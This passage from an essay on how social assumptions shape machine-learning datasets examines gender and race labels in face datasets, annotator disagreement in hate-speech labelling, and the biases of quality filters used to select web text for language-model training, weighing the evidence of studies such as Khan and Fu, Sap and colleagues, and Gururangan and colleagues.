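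Some of the usual quality checks made the gender categories look more secure than they were. In PubFig, a set of pictures of public figures, three crowdworkers labelled each picture, and a label was kept only if all three agreed. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it also removes the label from any face whose gender the workers read differently, and those faces are the best evidence that two categories might not be enough. In MORPH, a collection drawn from public records, 33 people had been recorded under more than one race. The team settled these cases by majority, by looking at the pictures until they broadly agreed, or by using the label "other". They treated the inconsistency as a fault in the records, though it could equally have been evidence about the categories.

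People outside the usual research teams had already questioned whether inferring gender from images made sense. According to *Identity + Algorithms*, a research group's page at the University of Colorado Boulder, Foad Hamidi, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Stacy Branham interviewed 13 transgender people in 2018 about software that does this. The interviewees' attitudes were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that a machine could recognise something so subjective, and they worried about privacy and the harm of being misgendered. More accurate labels would not answer the doubt about subjectivity, because it concerns what the labels are supposed to measure.

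Three of the 13 interviewees designed technology themselves, so they fit Patricia Hill Collins's description of outsiders within. The interviews are probably the clearest support for Harding in this episode, because the interviewers started from the lives of people whom the categories fit badly and came to question the categories. This doesn't show that nobody else could have done so, since the makers of two datasets, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark and IBM's Diversity in Faces, acknowledged in their own papers that using only two genders was a limitation.

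The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark was built to test commercial systems for unequal performance, but it still labeled people "male" or "female" because the systems and benchmarks being tested did. It would have been hard to measure those systems' errors with other categories. As a result, even a dataset made by critics added to the apparent consensus on using these two categories.

The four researchers who wrote the survey describe themselves as one Black and three white, all based in the United States and each of a different gender, with training that ranges from computer science to gender studies. They were partly insiders, and a careful reader with a checklist could have found much of what they reported. Reviewers could have asked every team where its categories came from, but they didn't, presumably because they thought they knew.

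### When many datasets agree

Two datasets that use the same names for races may still sort people differently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this on four face datasets that all use the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained one classifier on each dataset, assuming it would learn the annotators' rules, and then had all four classify the same faces.

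The classifiers were right about 81% to 93% of the time on new faces from their own dataset, but only 72% to 81% on the other three. To rule out the possibility that each dataset was too small to cover the world's faces, Khan and Fu split each one into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. With one exception, the three classifiers from a single dataset agreed with one another more than the classifiers from the four full datasets did, even though each was trained on far fewer faces. This suggests that the datasets' makers drew the boundaries between races differently.

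Agreement also varied by category, from 0.62 for faces labelled White to 0.78 for those labelled Black, on a version of kappa for several annotators. To test whether the higher agreement meant that the datasets had captured the category Black best, Khan and Fu collected pictures of eight ethnic groups, two from each region, and measured how consistently the four classifiers assigned them to any race.

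| Region | More consistent group | Less consistent group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and South East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Khan and Fu conclude that agreement about Black faces is high because all four datasets reflect the same narrow idea of who is Black. Most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa, so datasets that draw heavily on American pictures would contain few people who look Ethiopian. A developer could then report that a system is fair after testing it on equal numbers of Black and White faces, without having tested it on any East Africans.

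The evidence for this is suggestive, not strong. Each group had between 27 and 49 faces, which the researchers picked by hand from the web. All four classifiers also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so they were not fully independent, and this may explain some of their agreement. The contrast within each region is harder to explain this way, since the same four classifiers produced both numbers.

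The problem that the 200 comments showed with annotators also arises with datasets. Agreement between datasets supports a category scheme only to the extent that their makers arrived at it independently, and often they did not. Places, Visual Genome and ShapeNet, three other image datasets, also use categories from WordNet. The racial categories in Khan and Fu's four datasets derive partly from the United States census. Teams copy a scheme so that others can compare their results with earlier ones, as happened with the mushroom labels.

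A common scheme can still be right for a particular purpose. Khan and Fu cite an argument by Alex Hanna and colleagues that researchers can't ignore racial categories, because people are treated according to the race others believe them to be. A researcher testing whether a camera works poorly for people whom strangers see as Black needs labels that record how strangers see them. Those labels are defensible as long as nobody mistakes them for ancestry or for how the people pictured see themselves.

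Khan and Fu are computer vision researchers, and they adapted a method that others in their field had used to compare datasets of ordinary objects. The field's own techniques could therefore detect this assumption. But at least part of the question came from outside the field, since Khan and Fu cite sociological critics of racial categories and an earlier survey by Scheuerman and co-authors as background.

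### The people who apply the categories

A category's definition leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. If a client orders a thousand photographs of people in formal clothes, workers in Lagos and Oslo could both follow the instructions perfectly and send back very different collections.

In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed people who collect and label images for clients. Some were freelancers and others worked for outsourcing companies. Clients expected them to be quick and objective, almost like computers, but the workers relied on their own understanding of identity when choosing and labelling images. When a client's instructions did not account for this, the data ended up with unintended social biases. The researchers recommend that teams acknowledge workers' positions and plan for them, since trying to remove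 them as bias has not worked.

*Products of Positionality* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2024) argues that the outlook of tech workers, like that of annotators, shapes the identity concepts used in computer vision. An earlier study, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), examined who decides on the classifications and at what stage. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*, the researchers spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, and studied both the workers' own judgment and the structures and standards that shape their work.

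These studies show that bias can come from the labelling scheme as well as from the annotators. If a client offers only the labels "male" and "female", an annotator's views about gender can affect which label a face gets but can't add a third. If the client asks for "formal clothes" without defining them, the annotator's views almost entirely determine what counts as formal. Agreement scores would not reveal the first problem, and would reveal the second only if the client had hired annotators with different ideas of formal dress.

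Data workers are well placed to notice both because they see the instructions and the faces that don't fit them. They do the work but are excluded from the decisions about it. Nobody recorded what they knew until researchers took the time to interview them, though a client could have learned much of it by asking.

### What people still use

When researchers mention ImageNet, they usually mean the contest's 1,000 categories, which the team's clean-up left unchanged. Models scored nearly perfectly on them by 2019, so the contest had become less useful. But developers still use networks trained on ImageNet as a starting point for other tasks, as Khan and Fu did for their racial classifiers. People who downloaded the full collection before 2019 may still have the old person categories, because the team could take down only its own copy.

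The same is true of face datasets. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in June 2019, after a newspaper investigation into the use of people's pictures without consent. Two years later, Khan and Fu studied four datasets, including Racial Faces in the Wild, which consists of pictures from MS-Celeb-1M with new racial labels for measuring fairness. JAFFE remained available for non-commercial research after the exhibitions, but its makers began vetting each request instead of relying on an honour system.

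## Labels for hate speech and toxicity

Companies use software to find hateful posts, and the software learns from posts that annotators have labelled. Bad labels can lead a company to delete a friendly remark or leave a threat online. Dataset builders have tended to treat the label as a fact about the post that any competent reader could record. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic posts, describes the traditional assumption that each item has one correct label and that any disagreement is noise.

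### From a definition to a single answer

Annotators need to know what to look for, so most teams start with a definition. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. Of these datasets, 23 had no definition, 71 used a borrowed one and 41 used one written by their makers. Of the reported definitions, 60% mentioned the basis of the hatred, such as race or religion, and only 36% referred to the speaker's intent. A clumsy joke about Muslims could therefore count as hate speech in one dataset and not in another, even if the annotators within each team agreed perfectly.

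Wang and colleagues compare these definitions to "ideal types", the sociologist Max Weber's term for simplified concepts that researchers construct to understand something complicated. An ideal type stresses what interests the researcher and leaves out the rest, rather than describing an average case. They also borrow Weber's four kinds of social action, under which hate speech can be a calculated political tactic, an expression of belief, an outburst of anger, or a habit a community hardly notices. A team that has angry outbursts in mind may easily miss an antisemitic conspiracy theory written in coded language.

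They conclude that no definition will ever be complete and that each team should record the assumptions behind its own, whereas an earlier survey had recommended shared frameworks. Recording assumptions is sensible, but a team can record only the ones it has noticed.

Researchers chose the posts for 73 datasets by searching for keywords, so the annotators had little chance to disagree about hateful posts that contain none of those keywords.

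Some teams give annotators a detailed rule to apply (the prescriptive approach), while others ask for the annotators' own opinions (the descriptive approach). Prescriptive instructions are meant to settle in advance what counts as hateful, but they don't always succeed. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares human and machine labels for TikTok comments, notes that agreement on German hate speech is often low even when the guidelines are detailed.

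The available labels remove further distinctions. In 34 of the surveyed datasets, annotators could answer only yes or no. Another 54 had a hierarchy of labels, but 43 of those also began with a yes-or-no question. An annotator who thinks a word is friendly among friends but vicious from a stranger has to pick one answer, even without knowing who wrote the post.

Finally, the team merges the annotators' answers. For 48 datasets, the teams took a simple majority; for 27, they brought in more annotators; and for eight, they met to discuss the disputed posts. For nine, they discarded posts on which annotators disagreed, which makes a dataset look more reliable by removing its hardest examples.

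A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement, as it does in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, the workers were split on 405 (42.6%) only between "hate speech" and "offensive", the boundary that Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise. On the other 545, at least one worker chose "normal", so the vote more often hid a dispute about whether anything was wrong with the post at all.

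They then trained a model on the majority labels. It was right about 80% of the time on undisputed posts and 58% of the time on disputed ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the "right" label for a disputed post is usually one that two workers chose and a third rejected. A more serious problem is that the model's output didn't show which posts were disputed. When it was wrong about a post on the boundary between hate speech and offensiveness, its average confidence was still 0.71. This isn't surprising, since a two-to-one vote looked the same as a unanimous one in its training data.

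### Tweets in African American English

African American English is a dialect spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API, a widely used tool from Google's parent company that scores comments for toxicity, gave the first sentence 95% and the second 6%.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the source of such scores in the training labels. They examined two popular collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They used another group's statistical model, based on 60 million geolocated tweets and census data, to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.36 with "abusive"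 in the larger one. Its correlations with the more severe hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14 respectively.

A model trained on the smaller collection wrongly classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the dialect (94.3%) than on the other tweets (87.5%). Both can be true only if crowdworkers had labelled at least 87% of the dialect tweets in the test set offensive. A model that classifies nearly every tweet as offensive will have high accuracy on such tweets. Someone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the model worked better for Black users.

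The correlations don't prove that the labels are wrong. The makers of the smaller collection had started from 1,000 terms in a hate speech database, and those terms may have picked out tweets in the dialect that contained reclaimed slurs. Sap and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. But the pattern persisted when they ran their models on tweets from other sources, with the models more than twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive or abusive.

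Their experiment gives more direct evidence about the annotators. They collected five judgments on each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different crowdworkers in each. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how many judgments of tweets in African American English were a definite "yes".

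| What workers were told | Offensive to you? | Could be offensive to anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the tweet | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

If "maybe" counts as half a yes, the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both groups that received extra information. The average for "offensive to you" fell significantly, from 0.33 to 0.25, only when workers thought about race. The wording of the question mattered at least as much as the added information, because workers who saw only the tweet were far more likely to say it could offend someone than that it offended them.

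Workers who changed their answers may have learned more about what the words meant. They may also have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced once race came up, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show which answers were right, because three-quarters of the workers were white and nobody compared their answers with those of people who speak the dialect. It does show that the labels depended on more than the text, contrary to what the usual procedure assumed.

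Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in all five Twitter datasets they tested. Two of the three had helped to build the smaller dataset that Sap and colleagues criticised. Researchers inside the field therefore exposed the problem with ordinary statistical tools and criticised their own work, as Longino would hope. But they first needed a reason to sort tweets by dialect. Sap and colleagues took theirs partly from linguists who had studied how speakers of African American English use words that outsiders consider obscene. Harding could fairly point out that this knowledge began with the speakers.

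### What annotators believe

Two later studies suggest that if an annotator's background affects the label, whether hiring different annotators solves the problem depends a good deal on which differences matter. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports both. In the first, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts: five in African American English, five hostile to Black people and five containing swear words. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rating each post. Raters in both studies also answered questions about their beliefs.

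Raters' beliefs were strongly associated with how they rated the anti-Black posts. In the first study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, which means the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. People who thought hate speech does serious harm found the posts more offensive (0.45), and conservatives found them less so (−0.37). Race mattered less, with Black raters giving the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59.

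The associations between beliefs and ratings were much weaker for posts in African American English, though Sap and colleagues summarise the findings on both kinds of post side by side. People with higher scores for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, less than 1% of the variation. In the first study, no belief predicted how offensive people found the posts. In the second, which used many more posts, some containing slurs, conservatives did rate them as more offensive and more racist.

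They had also expected white raters to find the dialect more offensive than Black raters did, but found no such difference. This is a problem for any plan to correct the labels by balancing annotators' races. It fits Harding's view that belonging to a group doesn't automatically give someone a standpoint, though a simpler explanation is that race is a poor guide to who speaks or understands the dialect.

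Even people who know a slur well may disagree about whether a post containing it is hate speech. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ people and women have reclaimed. For each slur, members of the relevant community read 100 posts containing it and said whether they would report each one as hate speech. Agreement was very low, at 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Asking annotators to assume that the post's author belonged to their community hardly improved it.

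Only 21 people, recruited through organisations for people who work in AI, completed the task, so the exact figures may not hold for anyone else. Some of the disagreement probably also arose because the posts often gave little sign of who was speaking to whom. But the study is a good reason not to replace a majority vote of outsiders with one insider's opinion.

### Whose judgments the labels match

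Most teams make it hard to check whose outlook their labels reflect. Wang and colleagues found no information about annotators' demographics for 78 of the 135 datasets. To work around this problem, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked new people to label some of the same items and checked whose answers came closest to the existing labels.

Volunteers took part through LabintheWild, a website where people join online experiments to learn about themselves. They reported their backgrounds, judged short texts, and then saw how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like them. In all, 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 judgments. More than two-thirds of these were about how socially acceptable various actions are. For hate speech, 484 people gave 5,005 judgments on 300 items from the Dynahate dataset.

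For each group, Santy and colleagues averaged the members' answers to each item and correlated these averages with Dynahate's labels. A correlation of 1 would mean the group's averages rose and fell exactly in line with the labels.

| Group | Judgments | Correlation with Dynahate's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 3,622 | 0.70 |
| Other speakers | 1,020 | 0.46 |
| White | 1,831 | 0.69 |
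| Asian | 644 | 0.57 |
| Black | 287 | 0.56 |
| Latino | 239 | 0.43 |

The labels also matched the judgments of people with a college education (0.66) better than those of people with a doctorate (0.48). Dynahate's original annotators were mostly white, female, British, under 30 and native speakers of English, so the labels largely match the judgments of people similar to the annotators. Perspective API's scores, by contrast, matched the judgments of white volunteers slightly less well than those of any other ethnic group.

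However, the method favours large groups. Averaging several people's answers cancels out some of their individual quirks, so the average of a large group will follow almost any sensible label more closely than one person's answer does. If single judgments have a correlation of *r* with the label and of *c* with one another, the average of *k* judgments has a correlation with the label of

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*))

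White volunteers gave about six judgments per item, and Black volunteers gave about one. Suppose that *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.4 in both groups. A group with one judgment per item would then score 0.50, and a group with six would score 0.71, although its members agree with the label no more often. The gap between 0.69 and 0.56 in the table could therefore come entirely from the number of volunteers. Group size can't explain every difference, since people in their forties matched the labels better than people in their thirties did, despite giving fewer judgments. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had drawn equal numbers of judgments from each group.

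The volunteers were also not a random sample of any population. They had internet access, found the website and were curious enough to finish. A volunteer from Egypt who enjoys English-language quizzes may not be typical of Egyptians. Some groups were also tiny. The highest correlation, 0.77, was for people living in West and South Asia, but it rests on 21 judgments. Santy and colleagues accept that their sample doesn't represent the world and that people in the same group often have different beliefs. The results support the general claim that labels can fit some groups more closely than others, but they are weaker evidence of how any particular group would judge a post.

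### How agreement came to stand for quality

Many dataset builders treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, relate this habit to experimental psychology. Psychologists who brought computers into the laboratory gave people small, artificial tasks and recorded their responses precisely. They assumed culture made little difference to performance and generalised from Western students to everyone. Annotators similarly see one item on a screen, out of context, and choose from a fixed set of responses, and whoever ordered the labels assumes anyone else would do equally well.

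If annotators are interchangeable and each item has one correct label, two different answers can't both be right, and agreement is good evidence of quality. This reasoning is valid, and its premises may be close enough to the truth for simple perceptual tasks, but they are much less plausible for insults. Smart and colleagues point out that researchers nevertheless assume that as few as three annotators can find the correct label. Their history consists more of parallels than of documented influence, and they say they don't intend it as a unified account. There is at least one direct link, since kappa came from a psychologist.

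Economic pressure helps keep the habit going. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation published between 2020 and 2025. It reports that teams often choose annotators for speed, past accuracy and low disagreement with others. Workers who fear that they won't be paid for an unusual answer try to guess what the client wants. Several workers may then agree because they made the same guess, in which case the agreement score partly measures how well they understand the client. More teams now also ask people to check machine-suggested labels, and people tend to accept plausible suggestions.

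Munir and colleagues describe a "noisy sensor" fallacy, which is treating annotators as faulty instruments whose differences should be removed statistically. The criticism is fair where annotators have different values, but they go too far in writing that high agreement requires a team to eliminate dissenting annotators or labels, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement, sometimes for good reasons. Their review may also make the field look more critical of consensus than it is, because the search terms they used to find papers for screening included "positionality" and "epistemic justice".

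### The case for a single label

Munir and colleagues had three reviewers decide which papers to screen further, and required two of them to agree. This was reasonable because they needed a single list, and each paper had to be either included or excluded.

Similarly, a website has to keep a post or remove it, and its users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. If the rule forbids threats of violence, an annotator who labels a threat "acceptable" because threats don't bother them has misapplied it. Wang and colleagues, who generally criticize majority voting, accept that a single label is appropriate when a team wants everyone to follow one interpretation.

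A website that needs one decision per post can still use a dataset that publishes every vote, but it has to set its own threshold and decide whose votes to count. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about toxicity. A label that correctly applied a platform's policy may also become wrong when the policy changes, as Meta's and X's policies on transphobic speech have.

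### Telling an error from a difference of position

The other good argument for merging labels is that annotators make mistakes. They misread posts, click the wrong button or stop paying attention, and a team that keeps every disagreement will keep the mistakes too. It is hard to identify them without assuming that whoever was outvoted made one.

One way is to ask the annotators themselves. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues tried this on a less emotional task in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer in a sentence. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

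By this test, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. In one pair, the first sentence said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said it could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the three colleagues still accepted it, so a vote among them would have kept the error. Removing all the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, but pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels, so carelessness explained only some of the disagreement.

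This test can't expose an assumption that an annotator still holds. The first two annotators of the 200 comments could reread the 30 friendly ones a month later and confirm every label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also let annotators read one another's explanations, so someone might withdraw a label after learning something new, and the researchers would count that label as an error, just like a misclick.

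HateXplain's workers highlighted the words that justified their labels, so Muhumuza and colleagues could compare what two workers had noticed when they disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 73.1% of these pairs, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, and in some they were identical. This suggests that the workers had read the post but disagreed about when offensive language becomes hateful. However, even a distracted reader will spot a slur, so carelessness remains possible, and some workers could have misunderstood the difference between the two labels. With only three workers per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues say they can't determine why the workers disagreed.

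More information about the annotators would help separate mistakes from differences of position, since the differences should follow a pattern and the mistakes should be scattered. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model based on this idea. The model assumes that each group of annotators has its own correct label for each item. Each annotator gives the group's label with a probability that measures their reliability, and otherwise answers without regard to that label. The model uses the collected labels to estimate each group's views and each annotator's reliability.

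Ivey and colleagues tested their model on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. Its estimates of the annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an earlier model that assumes one correct label for everyone. It also recovered most of the minority's views, though less accurately when more answers were careless.

The simulated groups were unanimous apart from careless answers, but real groups rarely are. If members of a community sincerely disagreed about the reclaimed slurs, the model might treat their disagreement as poor work. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance. Grouping the raters of posts in African American English by race would have revealed little, because white and Black raters didn't differ, while grouping them by politics would have shown a difference in the larger set of posts.

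The experiment on dialect suggests a test that doesn't depend on choosing the right groups. A team could ask the same annotators to relabel disputed posts twice, first unchanged and then with facts about the dialect or the speaker. Labels that changed in the first round were probably slips. If a label changed only after the annotator learned the facts, the original label probably depended on missing information, provided that the annotator wasn't just trying to please the team. Annotators who still disagreed after both rounds would most likely have different views about what is offensive or what the rule should be. The team should also include undisputed posts, since an assumption that all the annotators share won't have caused a dispute.

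## Quality filters for web text

Before developers train a language model, they use software to discard a large share of the web pages they have collected. Nobody reads most of the discarded pages, so annotators have no chance to disagree about them. Much of the discarded text is useless to anyone, such as a privacy policy copied across thousands of sites. But the software also has to choose between, say, a news report and a teenager's farewell to her classmates, and developers call both kinds of choice filtering for "quality".

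Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) observe in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that people often treat quality filtering as a relatively neutral first step. They also point out that the 2020 paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gives Wikipedia as an example of high-quality text without precisely defining "quality".

### How developers train a filter

GPT-3's developers chose Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked in popular Reddit posts as examples of good text. They trained a classifier to tell this text from random pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Then they used it to score the pages in the archive and gave those with high scores a better chance of entering the training data.

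Gururangan and colleagues built a copy of this classifier from the published description. It gives weights to words and pairs of neighbouring words, adds up the weights for a page and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The training labels depended only on where a text came from, so a Wikipedia entry counted as good writing and a page from the random sample as bad writing, regardless of how well either was written.

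Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give a formula for the score. If *g* is how common a kind of page is among the good texts and *w* is how common it is on the web, a perfect classifier trained on equal amounts of both would give it a score of

*g* / (*g* + *w*)

Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the good texts and 4% of the web. Its score is 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33. Another kind makes up 1% of the good texts and 0.1% of the web, so its score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91. The second kind is less common in the good texts but scores much higher because it is so rare on the web.

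More recent filters often start from a language model's ratings. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one built by a team at the AI company Hugging Face. The team used Llama 3, a large model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Their prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that the ratings wouldn't favour highly technical pages.

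Llama 3 was too big to run on the whole collection, so the team trained a small classifier to imitate it. They used 410,000 of the ratings for training and the other 50,000 for testing, and treated Llama 3's ratings as the ground truth. They kept every page that the classifier scored at 3 or more. This reduced FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), to the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.

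"Educational" is a clearer standard than "high quality", and people can at least argue about whether it is the right one. The filter is still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu among the training data for a recent language model.

### What the GPT-3 filter did with school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the choice of good texts also favoured certain writers. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men, and few live in rural areas. In a public copy of the Reddit link collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the biggest contributors were British and American news outlets.

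To test this, they needed writing by people whose circumstances they could look up. They collected 910,000 articles published by 1,410 American high-school newspapers between 2010 and 2019 and scored each article with their copy of the filter. It gave 0.99 to an article about Nike's advertising campaign with the football player Colin Kaepernick, and 0.001 to an interview in which a student about to graduate advised younger students to drink coffee and hand in their work.

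They then ran a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. The table gives each topic's effect relative to articles about food.

| Feature of the article | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the presidential election | +35 |
| About sports | +25 |
| About music | +11 |
| About films | +6 |
| About school and college | −4 |
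| About Christmas, clothes and holidays | −6 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Uses "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |

A second regression compared the average scores of 968 schools with census data and education statistics. Scores were higher for large schools, urban schools, and schools in areas with more college graduates or more expensive houses. Each effect was modest. A doubling of home values, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, corresponded to a one-point increase in the average score. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on privilege.

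The effects add up, though. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between two hypothetical schools. One has 250 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of local adults have degrees and a typical house costs $100,000. The other has 2,000 students and is in a county that is 5% rural, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $400,000.

All the school characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in scores. The effect of home values was no longer statistically significant when Gururangan and colleagues added either the students' race or the local Republican vote to the regression. With the vote included, the effect of living in a rural area disappeared too. Rural areas tend to vote Republican, so the two effects are hard to separate. The finding about education held up in every version of the regression, so it is more reliable than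 the finding about wealth.

The filter doesn't seem to measure good writing in other settings, which weakens the argument that students at well-funded schools score higher because they write better. Gururangan and colleagues ran it on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between its scores and the examiners' marks. The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether to travel with a tour guide, which tend to draw on personal experience, averaged 0.05.

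Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources did not differ significantly in their scores. One article that scored 0.93 falsely accused the German government of starving unvaccinated people to death. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and also lower than a collection of fan fiction.

If a filter's score measures neither truth nor skill, "quality" is a misleading name for what is mostly a resemblance to encyclopedias, books and news. The filter is meant to remove junk, so it would be unfair to expect it to identify truth or literary merit. Gururangan and colleagues also acknowledge that examiners and prize committees have social preferences of their own.

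The usual technical check would not have revealed this. The copied classifier was 91.7% accurate, but that figure measures only how well it could tell where a text came from. The idea for a different test came partly from sociolinguists, who use the term "language ideology" for common and often unspoken beliefs about which ways of using language are better. This is close to what Harding means by a value that a whole community shares. But the people who applied the idea were mostly insiders, and two had worked on the earlier study of dialect and toxicity labels.

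### Whose websites get through

School newspapers are a narrow test, because they cover one kind of writing in one country. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) looked at 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves. The team, which included Lauren Klein, a co-author of *Data Feminism*, used software to extract each site's subject, its likely country and, for individuals, the roles people gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "mother". They then ran ten filters on another page from each site, six for quality and four for whether the page is in English.

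The team imagined a strict developer who kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages and a lenient one who discarded only the bottom 10%. If a person's role made no difference, the strict developer would keep about 10% of the pages in every role, and the lenient one would discard about 10%. With a copy of the GPT-3 filter, the strict developer would keep 38% of pages by news correspondents, and the lenient one would discard 33% of pages by home inspectors.

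The roles a classifier favoured depended on which texts it used as examples of good writing. A classifier that used only Wikipedia gave high scores to pages by sopranos and conductors, while one that used Reddit links gave high scores to pages by game developers. The method also mattered, because another filter based on Wikipedia, which measured how predictable a page's wording was, produced a ranking of topics that had a correlation of only 0.38 with the Wikipedia classifier's.

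Some results surprised the team. They expected organisations to score higher than individuals because organisations can pay for editing, but nearly every filter favoured individuals. They also found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its scores. More prestigious occupations did score higher, but the effect was small, and a page's topic usually mattered more than its author. Excluding home inspectors' pages does not disadvantage an oppressed group, but it leaves a model with less information about damp and wiring.

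One of the four filters that select English text was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. This was partly because many of the Asian sites were about industrial equipment, a topic that scores low in every region. But Asia still had the lowest scores on all four filters after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic. Some low scores occurred because the filters misclassified English text containing Asian names as another language, and others because the pages contained two languages.

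Developers usually apply these filters to whole pages as though each page were in one language, but a page on a shop's website may be in both English and Chinese. The losses may be larger than the study reported, because the team had already dropped pages that one of the filters scored as unlikely to be in English.

### The C4 word blocklist

C4, a widely used collection of web text, is filtered by rules, one of which discards any page that contains a word from a list of "bad words", most of them sexual. This rule is neutral in that it follows a fixed procedure, but it assumes that a word is equally objectionable wherever it appears, so it can remove a sex educator's advice along with pornography. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Jesse Dodge and colleagues that such lists removed harmless text by sex educators and queer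 people.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared C4 with a version that skips the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of all documents, reducing the collection from about 395 million to 365 million. It removed 37% of the documents that a classifier had identified as African American Language (called African American English in the toxicity studies), reducing their number from 447,032 to 280,604.

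Native speakers who read a sample of those documents thought the blocklist had removed many texts that were inappropriate or reinforced stereotypes, as its makers intended. But it missed similar texts whose authors had replaced a few letters with asterisks.

Stranisci and colleagues tested the same blocklist and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. The blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women, compared with 47.3% for men.

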